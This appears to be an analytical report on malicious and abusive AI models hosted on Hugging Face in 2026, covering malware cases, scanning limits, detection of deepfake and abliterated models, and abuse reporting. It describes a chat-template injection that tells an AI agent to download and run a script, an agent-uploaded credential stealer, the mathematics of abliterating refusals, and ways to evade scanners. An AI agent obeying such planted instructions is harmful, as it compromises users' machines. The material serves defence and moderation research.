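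Chat templates are a newer route of attack. A chat template is a small program, stored with the model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The usual loading software runs it in a restricted environment, so it can't normally touch the operating system, but it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Düzgün found three models from an account called timdedid whose templates inserted a fake system instruction when a user's message contained the words "What is". The instruction told an AI agent to download a script and run it. The attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden template instructions in July 2025, but Düzgün knew of no earlier public report of real attacks that combined them with a program hidden in the model file.

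An attacker can also simply ask users to run a malicious script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and included instructions to run an accompanying script. The script printed fake training output while it downloaded a program that stole saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

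### What scanning at upload can catch

Hugging Face automatically scans files when they are uploaded. An antivirus scanner compares each file with patterns from known malware. A pickle scanner lists the functions a file would call, without running it, and warns if any are dangerous. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply scanners. In an incident that HiddenLayer analysed, Hugging Face also sent the files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines.

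These methods work on known malware and on pickle files with suspicious calls, but they are much weaker on custom Python code. Antipov reports that both companies' scanners missed the fake Qwen2 models because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code would do. Malicious code of this kind is hard to recognise because many legitimate scripts also download and install a file.

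The harmful program may not be in the repository. The fake OpenAI release got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so its owner could change what the script did without changing any files on Hugging Face. A scan on the day of upload also misses any later changes to the repository. The Mir2k models, which carried a Windows trojan behind their weights, had clean chat templates until 26 November, two to four days after upload.

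File size also limits scanning. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, in its documentation, promises a malware scan only for files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 GB even at half a byte each. The trojan was only 11.47 MB, but it was attached to a file over the 2 GB limit.

Catching one malicious file may achieve little, as a case from 24 November shows. JFrog found that an AI agent, directed by someone JFrog could not identify, had uploaded a fake Llama model containing two malicious pickle files. Fourteen seconds later the agent tested the model on its own machine, and its theft program posted the agent's own keys on Hugging Face. Within about five hours the same account had a new name and a new fake model. The new model had no weights, and therefore no pickle files to scan, and Hugging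 Face displayed no warning.

A host could catch more by loading each new model on an isolated machine and watching what it does, which is how Ali found the malicious LoRA. Doing this for very roughly 3,000 new repositories a day would be expensive, though perhaps not unreasonably so for small files. Some malware also checks whether it is running in a test environment and does nothing harmful if it is. HiddenLayer found several such checks in the program behind the fake OpenAI release.

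### The cases of 2026

The dates below come from security firms and news articles. None of these sources gives the hour when Hugging Face received a report, so response times can only be estimated as ranges.

| Case | Upload | Detection | Removal | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six repositories from the account anthfu | 24 April | By 7 May | Not published | Not published |
| LoRA named test-lora-weights | Not published | By 5 May | Still public on 5 May | Not published |
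| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter | Not published | 7 May | By 8 May | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
| Fake Qwen2 models | From September | By late October | Main model by 31 October, one copy still up | 28,412 for the main model by 28 October |
| Credential stealer made by an AI agent | 24 November | 24 November | 24 November | No known victims |
| Five GGUF models | 21 to 24 November | 26 November | 27 or 28 November | 2,428 by 27 November, 2,807 by 28 November |
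| Fake game-cheat Spaces | Not published | By 1 December | Host still investigating on 1 December | Not published |

In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information in text. A fake repository copied its description almost word for word and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer first reported over 200,000 downloads of the fake, then about 244,000 in under 18 hours. It considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence on the likes is good, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-made patterns. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the figure of 244,000 with the same warning. The number of people who ran the repository's script is unknown.

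HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning, Pacific time. Hugging Face therefore responded within about a day and a half, and quite possibly within an hour or two. Six other repositories in the same campaign had gone unnoticed for longer. The account anthfu had uploaded them on 24 April with nearly the same loading script, which fetched its commands from the same address. They had been on the site for 13 days when HiddenLayer connected them to the fake Privacy Filter. Detection took up most of the time those six were online, unless Hugging Face left them up for weeks after the report.

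The company Pluto Security traced a campaign of fake Qwen2 models, which started in September, to 31 repositories on seven accounts. It found the first wave only because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese host ModelScope removed the accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The known dates aren't enough to work out the response time for either wave. However, the automatic scanners detected nothing and the discovery depended on the attacker's mistake, so detection was very probably the slow part here too.

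The main model's 28,412 downloads are not a count of infected servers, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly and the malware ran only if the user had allowed custom code. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Uploading is free, so even this modest return may make another attempt worthwhile.

The agent's credential stealer was caught and disabled faster than any other case on record. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the day they appeared: the two fake models, nine test uploads and two repositories meant to hold stolen data. It was an easy case because the attacker's own software had published its secrets on the host's site.

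GGUF is the file format that most people use to run language models at home. The account timdedid uploaded three malicious GGUF models on 21 and 22 November, and Mir2k uploaded two on 22 and 24 November. Düzgün's scan on 26 November found all five, two to five days after they were uploaded. For the Mir2k pair, the delay was less than a day if measured from when the attacker activated the template with instructions for users to run the trojan.

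The five models came down late on 27 November or on 28 November, within about two days of the scan. These dates reconcile news reports that seem to disagree. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that all five were still online. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, and KIberblick confirmed this through Hugging Face's own interface a day later.

Meanwhile, the download counter had risen from 2,428 to 2,807. Those 379 extra downloads, about 14% of the total, roughly indicate how many a faster response could have prevented, though some were probably by researchers who had read the warning and wanted a sample. According to ThreatRoundup, a single Mir2k model accounted for the largest share of the earlier downloads, 1,488. People who downloaded it before 26 November got the trojan without the template that would have prompted them to start it.

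Ollama was slower. On 29 November its copy of a timdedid model was still available and showed 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the file's digital fingerprint exactly matched the one in Düzgün's report, so Ollama could have identified the copy automatically by checking its library against the published list.

JFrog counted 3,501 Spaces on Hugging Face that advertised video game cheats and led visitors towards malware on other sites, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). A Space can serve an ordinary web page, so these needed no model, and a model scanner had nothing to examine. Most of the 175 accounts involved were created in 2025, and some appeared to be stolen, so distrusting new accounts would not have stopped them.

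The pages linked to 1,559 repositories on GitHub, the largest host of code. At the peak, a new repository appeared about every half minute for 11 hours. GitHub had already deleted an earlier wave of about 500 within days. At the peak rate, the attacker could replace that many in about four hours.

Removing a package from one platform can also leave working parts of the attack on another. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious npm package that used Hugging Face to distribute its malware and stored stolen data in private datasets there. If npm deletes the package, those files stay on Hugging Face until someone reports them to its staff, and outside researchers can't find private datasets by browsing.

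### Why these cases don't give a typical lifetime

In the campaigns whose dates allow a comparison, finding the malware generally took days or weeks, and removing it took hours or a day or two. These times can't be used to estimate how long infected models usually last, because they come only from cases that somebody found and thought worth writing about.

Published lifetimes of malicious models can be misleading because they can omit models that scanners stop quickly and models that nobody finds. Suppose attackers upload ten infected models in a month. The host's scanner stops six within minutes, and nobody writes about them. Researchers find three after five days and publish their results. Nobody finds the last one. The published lifetime is five days, but the median for all ten is a few minutes, and the mean grows every day that the undiscovered model stays online. Data on the models the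 scanner stopped could come only from the host's logs, and no one has a list of the undiscovered ones.

Düzgün's scan comes closest to avoiding this problem because it did not depend on complaints. It covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, including 226,310 with GGUF files, and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious repositories, about one in 655,000.

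That rate is very low, but it covers only what the scan looked for. Düzgün's published tool checks chat templates and data hidden after the weights, so a repository with malicious Python code, like the fake Qwen2 models, could have passed. The scan also ran on a single day, so it missed everything the host had already removed, such as the 13 repositories it disabled two days earlier.

All five malicious GGUF models found by the scan were less than a week old. If such models normally survived for months, a complete scan should have found some older ones, so either Hugging Face had been removing earlier examples or attackers had only just started using the method. The second explanation is more likely because Düzgün found no earlier public report of the full technique. If it is correct, repeating the scan in a few months would give much better evidence of how long such files last.

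### Flagging a file without removing it

The handling of the malicious LoRA, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, went wrong at a different step, removal. When Ali reported it to Hugging Face on 5 May, the site already marked it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Labelling suspicious files is a reasonable alternative to deleting them automatically, because pickle scanners also flag harmless files with unusual code. Researchers also upload deliberately dangerous files to test scanners or demonstrate an attack. Ohm and colleagues set aside 59 such packages alongside their 469 malicious ones, roughly one in nine of the total. The LoRA's name suggested that it too was a test or demonstration. Ali still judged its behaviour malicious, and collecting the contents of a user's environment variables is hardly necessary for a demonstration.

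A label, though, helps only people who see it and take it seriously. A program that fetches a model by name doesn't open the web page where the warning appears. Even a direct warning may achieve little. Shen and colleagues found that after people's phones warned them about a harmful app, they kept it for about three more weeks on average. Someone who has chosen to try an uncensored model from a stranger may be no quicker to react to a small notice beside a file name.

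A host's measured response time also depends on whether labelling or removal counts as the response. If Hugging Face counted the label, the LoRA would be a success with a very short response time, even though the file had still not been removed on 5 May. A quarantine would have avoided this problem, because it stops downloads while keeping the file for whoever has to decide whether it was only a test.

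## Finding models built to cause harm

A LoRA for making fake nudes of a particular woman starts to do harm when somebody uses it to make pictures. The file need not contain malware, so a malware scanner will correctly pass it.

A host can also draw evidence from what the uploader writes about the model, what the model does when run, and how its weights differ from those of the model it came from.

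| Evidence | What the host needs | What it learns | Rough cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Name, tags, model card, sample images | The use that the uploader advertises | 1 cent |
| Behaviour | A machine to run the model, test prompts, a way to judge the results | Whether the model produces harmful output | 20 cents for an image model, perhaps $30 for a very large language model |
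| Weights | The uploaded file and its base model | What somebody changed, and whether the file is a copy | A few cents |

The cost estimates assume that a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's bill for modifying GLM-5.3, which implies that rate.

### What the uploader says

Many uploaders of harmful models openly state what the models are for. Wang and colleagues found one deepfake model whose maker wrote that the training pictures came from a particular content creator's OnlyFans, X, Instagram and Reddit accounts. Software can easily detect such statements. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify image models from their titles, tags, descriptions and sample images, it found about 94% of the harmful uses that two human experts had identified in a sample. At a cent per model, a host could check all 3.27 million repositories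 on Hugging Face this way for about $33,000.

The obvious way for a maker to avoid detection is to write no description. Wang and colleagues looked at 942 Hugging Face repositories that store files for an archive of image models, and 80% had no model card or an empty one. A host could require a description, but a maker can always write something bland and explain the real purpose in a private chat group. Other makers disguise revealing words, for example by writing "Su1cide", which defeats a simple keyword filter but probably not a language model.

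Harmless models can also look malicious. A model that detects nude images so websites can block them may well have "NSFW" (not safe for work) in its name, and a model that helps analysts recognise malware will have a model card full of words about attacks.

### What the model does

Running the model seems like a better test because the uploader can't evade it with a misleading description, but it works less well for image models than one might expect. AI Forensics took the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person, and typed "Same pose, same face, but topless". Seven complied. The researchers had picked the models for their prominence and had not looked for ones that advertise undressing. A host that deleted every model that failed this test would lose most of its popular image editors.

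Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 models advertised for harmful uses and to 18 of the general-purpose models they were built on, then had another AI model score how harmful the pictures were, from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07. The models advertised for harmful uses averaged 3.42 on prompts matching their advertised use, or 3.49 when the prompt included the trigger, a word or phrase that activates what a LoRA has learned. Because the averages are so close, a cutoff score would probably misclassify many models of both kinds.

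A LoRA of one woman's face does add her face to what the base model can produce, but the tester needs the trigger to detect this, and only about 77% of the models in the study disclose it. A maker who gives the trigger only to customers has a good chance of passing the test. The tester also has to recognise the person in the picture. Software can compare a face with photographs of celebrities, but only 3.6% of the requests that AI Forensics logged on its own Spaces involved recognisable people. A host has no reference photograph of somebody's classmate, and keeping such photographs would raise serious privacy concerns.

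Cost is less of an obstacle, because a large host could afford to test every model. Running 34 prompts with and without a trigger produces 68 pictures per model, which at five seconds each takes about six minutes and costs about 20 cents. Wang and colleagues tested only a sample because of the expense, but on these assumptions testing all 23,947 models would have required about 1.6 million pictures and $4,500 of computing, plus the cost of judging the results.

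Language models give a much clearer result, because a tester can count refusals. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests as released, and between 2% and 12% after Anthropic abliterated it. A few dozen prompts would be enough to tell the two versions apart. The expense is in running the model, which comes in 141 files and needs data-centre hardware. A test that used 16 graphics processors for an hour would cost $32.

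A model that refuses the test prompts may still help an attacker. The unmodified GLM-5.3 went along with 64% of simulated attacks when Anthropic's researchers told it that it was part of a security exercise. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the safeguards of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. A refusal test is therefore good at finding edited models, but it can miss unedited ones that criminals could use.

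A host could check what people do with Spaces, because the models run on its own servers. AI Forensics had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found that only 3% screened their output and none screened user input. It counted safeguards written by the Spaces' developers and did not measure how many Spaces Hugging Face removes, so The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) is wrong to say that Hugging Face enforces its policy on just 3% of the tools.

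Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked the company whether it had ever tried. Whoever controls a Space's code can read its prompts, which is how AI Forensics collected 1,081 of them in a week. Fitting one filter to 1.5 million Spaces, each with its own code, would be much harder. But the company could start by requiring an output check in the few hundred most popular image Spaces, which looks feasible.

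### What somebody changed in the weights

A host already stores most of the popular base models, so it can subtract a base model's weights from an upload's. If W is a table of weights in the base model and W′ is the same table in the upload, the difference is D = W′ − W. A fine-tune normally stays close to its parent, while unrelated models differ a lot everywhere, so the size of D shows whether the uploader has named the right base model.

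Abliteration leaves a distinctive pattern in D. Let r be the direction in the model's activity that the editor suppresses. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each internal state, r is a list of 4,096 numbers, scaled to length 1. Removing it from whatever the table produces gives:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

D = −r(rᵀW)

Every column of D is a multiple of r, so two lists of 4,096 numbers describe the entire change to a table of about 16.8 million entries. Ordinary training rarely produces a change this simple. If the same pattern appears in many tables, somebody has almost certainly removed a behaviour on purpose. To confirm that the behaviour was refusal, the host can compute the refusal direction by comparing the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then check whether that direction matches r.

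This check fails if the host doesn't have the base model, and it gets harder if the uploader has trained the model further or merged it with another. Quantizing a model rounds nearly every number, which adds noise to D and may hide a small edit. Even a perfect match shows only that the model no longer refuses, not what its maker wanted it for.

A LoRA is easier to compare, because the file already contains the change, BA, but a host can't tell from those numbers who is in the training pictures. The weights are more useful for recognising a model that a moderator has already judged. The simplest way is with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share the hashes of models they have removed. That would catch exact copies with little effort, but changing one number in the file gives it a completely different hash.

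Comparing the numbers directly is more robust, if the host does it properly. Suppose that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The maker can choose any invertible table M with 16 rows and 16 columns, then replace B with BM and A with M⁻¹A. Practically every number in the file changes, but

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

so the LoRA works exactly as before. A host that compares the two files number by number would miss the copy. If it multiplies the tables first and compares the products, it will find it, and the extra computing costs next to nothing.

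A model's parent is, on its own, fairly weak evidence that the model was built to cause harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) examined search results for video models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the NSFW results and 41% of the others. Learning that a video model derives from Wan therefore multiplies the odds that it is NSFW by 62/41, or about 1.5, and most NSFW models need not involve a real person.

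Some parent models are more useful than others for deciding which derivatives to check. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.x, and Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 NSFW models derived from it on Civitai, compared with 37,075 derived from the unfiltered 1.x versions. Differences in popularity explain some of that gap, but a host with limited time would still do well to check derivatives of 1.x first.

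### Five false alarms for every correct flag

Suppose a host runs a classifier over 3.27 million repositories, of which 6,500 are harmful. The classifier catches 94% of the harmful ones, about the rate GPT-5 achieved on descriptions, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of the rest.

correct flags = 0.94 × 6,500 = 6,110

false flags = 0.01 × 3,263,500 ≈ 32,600

share of flags that are correct = 6,110 / 38,700 ≈ 16%

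About one in six flagged models is harmful, and the classifier still misses 390 harmful models. Harmless models outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless models produces more false flags than correct ones. If the host deleted every flagged model, it would delete about five legitimate projects for each harmful one.

In Wang and colleagues' study, by contrast, about 88% of the labels were correct, but their keyword search had already narrowed the pool to mostly harmful models. The same classifier would do much worse on a random sample from Hugging Face, where most models have nothing to do with nudity or violence.

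So people would have to review the flags. At ten minutes each, 38,700 flags would take about 6,450 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one moderator, but the host would have to clear this backlog only once. New uploads would take much less work. At 3,000 repositories a day and the same rates, the classifier would produce about 36 flags, five or six of them correct, and one person could review them in six hours. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, the daily total would be about 155 flags, which four or five moderators could handle. The low base rate rules out automatic deletion, but screening is still practical for a company of any size.

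The host could also run a behaviour test on the flagged models before anybody looks at them. If that test caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about 5,500 harmful and 1,630 harmless models would remain, and 77% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which often won't be true. A model made for training security staff has a description full of attacks and complies with requests for attacks, so both tests would wrongly flag it.

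Ten minutes is also optimistic for difficult cases. A moderator can easily read a page advertising fake nudes of a named actress in that time, but would need longer to decide whether a hacking model is meant for criminals or for the people defending against them. Moderators would spend most of their time on cases like the hacking model.

### How many there are

The best-known count of deepfake models is in *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford. It found nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfake images, mainly on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. The count is based on the models' published metadata, so it depends on what uploaders chose to disclose.

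Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms that people often use as coded labels: "realistic", "teen", "young", "girl", "petite", "nudif" and "undress". They limited the search to NSFW generators on Civitai and to image and video generators on Hugging Face. In May 2026, the search returned over 29,000 models.

This figure is much weaker evidence than the Oxford one. Kamachee and colleagues warn that a single term in a model's name does not show that it specialises in abuse. "Undress" is fairly strong evidence, but "realistic" could describe any model that makes photorealistic images, and "girl" fits many cartoon characters. Nobody ran the 29,000 models to see what they produce. The search also misses models whose makers avoided the terms, so the true number of abusive models could be higher or lower than 29,000. The figure is best read as the number of models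 a moderator would have to start by checking.

The counts also can't be combined into a trend. Wang and colleagues found 935 likeness models, a small fraction of the Oxford total. This is presumably in part because Civitai banned such models in May 2025, after the Oxford researchers had collected their data. The count is also lower because Wang and colleagues used only ten search words per category and kept only the models their classifier was most confident about. 404 Media's 2025 report of 5,000 likeness models on Hugging Face also suggests that a narrow search misses many.

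### The dispute over abliterated models

The example's 6,500 harmful models are based on a real count, but people disagree about whether the counted models are harmful. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

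Hugging Face can find these models with its own search box. It then has to decide which of them were designed for attacks, since those are the ones its content policy bans.

The GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face removed in early October, with "offensive cyber" in its name, was a straightforward case. But when Stokel-Walker checked in November, he found several other models that seemed to break the policy just as plainly. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative, uploaded from another account, described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. Audnai, who had uploaded the removed model, was also advertising an unrestricted version of another model, Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one model, which may have been the only one somebody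 had reported.

Models built to cause harm are more dangerous than they were a year ago because the base models have improved. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it can build complete exploits by itself (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In one test, Vonk reports, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, with abliteration at the top of that range.

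Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. CAISI, in a separate assessment that supports part of the finding, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, though about four months behind the best American ones. There is less evidence of actual damage. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

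Security experts object mainly to how easy the hosts make it to get models without safeguards. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everybody a model with the safeguards already removed. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about encouragement than information, because some abliterated models respond cheerfully to a plan for a bomb.

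Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, replies that such a model is just "an answering machine". He objects to a handful of companies deciding what everybody else may ask, and fears that powerful people will keep unrestricted models for themselves. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals as practical uses, and Hunter himself says police may want to simulate a terrorist attack. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research led to the technique, told Stokel-Walker he feels "a bit torn".

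Hugging Face has needed a less restricted model itself. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recounts that when AI agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This involved submitting large amounts of real attack data, and it did not work. Boudier advises other companies to have an open model ready on their own machines. This is a good argument for open models but a weaker one for abliterated models, because an ordinary open model may not refuse to read an attacker's logs.

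How much a removal achieves depends partly on how hard it is to make another copy. Heretic can abliterate a small model in a few minutes. Anthropic spent about $4,400 abliterating GLM-5.3 and thinks an experienced team could do it for $1,200, which is not much for anybody who can pay for the hardware to run it. A skilled attacker loses very little when a host deletes an abliterated model. The deletion might stop people who would download a finished model but never make one, like the man in the chat room, if his story is true. A security researcher who can run Heretic also loses little, which weakens the case for leaving everything up.

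Hugging Face's present rule depends on what a model was designed for, and in practice the best evidence of that is what the uploader wrote. This makes the rule easy to apply, and it does not penalize researchers who have removed refusals for their own reasons. But uploaders can also evade it easily. For example, Audnai could upload the deleted model again without the last four words of its name, and a moderator would then have no advertised purpose to object to.

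## What happens to an abuse report

When a host's own checks miss a malicious model, somebody else has to report it. The report has to reach a person who can remove the model and give that person a reason to do so. Some reports are mistaken or dishonest, so a host that acts on all of them will also remove harmless models.

### Where a report goes

To report a model on Hugging Face, a user opens a menu on the repository's page, picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working or other) and describes the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the site then opens a public discussion. The uploader can answer there, and other visitors can read the exchange.

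Hugging Face wants users and uploaders to settle problems between themselves where they can. In its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company's ethics team asked repository owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports. If users flag a model as high-risk, staff consider showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private or control who can download it, or disabling access. Audnai's remaining abliterated GLM-5.3 already has a download control, since Stokel-Walker found that users must accept conditions to get its files. If accepting them takes one click, the control will stop very few people.

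Public discussion works well for honest mistakes. If a university lab has forgotten to document a model's biases, a comment will probably get a correction. But a woman who finds a tool for making fake nudes of her would have to complain underneath it, where its users can read what she writes. Hugging Face staff have mentioned receiving private reports, but the company's instructions for reporting a repository describe only the public route.

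The table shows where different complaints to Hugging Face go. The copyright and appeal procedures come from *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, which archives platforms' rules.

| Complaint | Where it goes | What the sender supplies | Promised timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repository breaks the rules | A public discussion on its page | A reason and a description | None |
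| A comment breaks the rules | The moderation team | A reason | None |
| A repository infringes copyright | A dedicated e-mail address | A takedown notice | If the uploader contests it, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action |
| A moderation decision was wrong | The legal team's e-mail address | Arguments and evidence | A reply, but no deadline |

Users who are still unhappy after an appeal can go to a certified dispute body outside the company. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* points out that the policy sets no timeline for resolving complaints.

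Some other services keep reports private. According to *Reporting Abusive Content*, Invoke, a platform for making images with AI, takes reports by e-mail and asks for the model's address, a description and evidence. For browser add-ons, Mozilla tells the reporter when its moderators find no violation, and in most cases lets the reporter appeal. Model hosts would do well to copy this, because otherwise someone whose report leads to no action can't tell whether a moderator rejected it or nobody read it.

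Published response times would help outsiders judge a host, but few are available. The domain registrar NiceNIC publishes its average, while Hugging Face's policy doesn't set a target. Civitai has described its safety work in a survey for Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, so the report's information about Civitai depends on the company's own answers.

Reporting a wrapper is harder, because the person reporting it may not know which company's model it uses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that even many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. One OpenAI form has four required questions, while the form of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has 18 to 20. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which could deter a criminal chatbot's customers from reporting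 it.

### What followed reports about models

Transformer's June 2026 investigation of deepfake tools aimed at politicians is the best-known complaint to a model host. A single Hugging Face user had uploaded more than a dozen LoRAs, none with an age restriction, for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included a prominent woman in the White House, one of the country's top judges and several well-known commentators. The file names showed that the LoRAs worked with BigLust, a model that people mainly use to make pornography.

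These cases were easy to judge because Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. Transformer sent the company every link it had found but had received no answer to its request for comment when it published on 25 June, so the article can't show how long a removal took. The only current politician it named among the targets was Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had already spoken publicly about deepfakes of herself.

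The response to press reports in 2025 is better documented. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that thousands of models of real people were still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media revealed they were there. By contrast, half of phishing pages disappear within hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since 5,000 models take longer to review than one fake login page, but the host could have started with the most blatant ones on the first day.

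Hugging Face eventually removed some of the tools the two outlets had found. But a year later, Transformer found that most of the uploaders from its earlier investigation still had accounts and many similar tools were still on the site. The company seems to have used the articles mainly as lists of links to delete. When Ali reported the malicious LoRA in May 2026, she also recommended checking the account for related uploads. That check takes a moderator a few minutes and may save the next victim from having to report the same uploader.

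AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its audit of image-editing Spaces before publishing it in July 2026, and included some of the company's feedback. Two days after publication, Senator Hassan sent the company a letter, which the Joint Economic Committee released. By then Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use and said it was working on the problem. Hassan asked the company to provide a timeline, the number of tools it had identified and removed, and an explanation of how a victim can notify it, all by 20 August.

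### What makes a report work

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) tested how abuse reports affect the cleanup of hacked websites that spread malware. They took sites reported to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation, over two months in autumn 2011, and sent detailed notices about some, brief notices about others and none about the rest. After a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

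The difference was 19 percentage points after one day and 17 points after sixteen, so a notice had nearly all of its effect on the first day. Brief notices worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another source didn't help. If the same holds for models, one report that explains exactly what is wrong will achieve more than many people pressing the report button.

Sending a reminder can still help, because hosts lose emails. In a 2004 Dutch test, described below, two providers acted only after a second complaint.

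Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, tested whether it matters who sends the report. They had a private list of about 7,000 web addresses infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers, and nobody had yet notified the site owners. They drew a random sample of 486 addresses and randomly assigned them to four groups. In three groups, the site owners and their hosting companies got the same detailed e-mail, with a different sender for each group, while the fourth group got no e-mail. The researchers then checked the sites for 16 days.

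| Sender | Sites in first campaign | Clean after 16 days | Sites in second campaign | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual with a Gmail address | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| Delft University of Technology | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Notices clearly helped in both campaigns, but the differences between senders were not statistically significant. StopBadware looked better in the first campaign, although with only 20 sites, its lead over the unknown individual was about two sites. The lead disappeared in the larger second campaign.

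Cleanup rates were lower in the second campaign, which Cetin and colleagues attribute to a change in the malware. An infected page now showed an error message to anyone who opened the malicious file on its own, so a host that followed up the report could easily conclude that nothing was wrong. Moderators may make the same mistake with a LoRA that needs a secret trigger word. A good report on such a model should include the trigger, the file name and the steps for reproducing the result.

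The host made a large difference too. All six infected sites at InMotion, an American host, were clean by the end, compared with about a fifth of the 38 at OVH in France. Hosts and owners who replied to the notice were also more likely to act. Four days after the notice, 64% of sites were clean where a person replied, 43% where the reply was automatic, and 29% where nobody replied. An automatic reply suggests that the company has a working system for complaints.

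*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study, reached a similar conclusion. It followed 760,935 hijacking incidents that Google identified between July 2014 and June 2015. Contacting the people running the sites directly raised the likelihood of cleanup by over 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. The study was observational, so some of the effect may be because people who are easy to contact also look after their sites better.

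The owner of a hacked website is a victim and usually wants the malware gone, but someone who uploaded a nudification tool on purpose doesn't want it removed. Writing to the uploader will therefore rarely achieve much, though a model host can delete the file without the uploader's help. The finding about detailed evidence should also apply to models, because a moderator with hundreds of reports to read needs to see quickly what is wrong.

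I expect the finding about senders to carry over only for malware, which a host can check for itself. A moderator can't tell from a picture whether the woman in it consented, and may reasonably give her lawyer's complaint more weight than one from an anonymous account.

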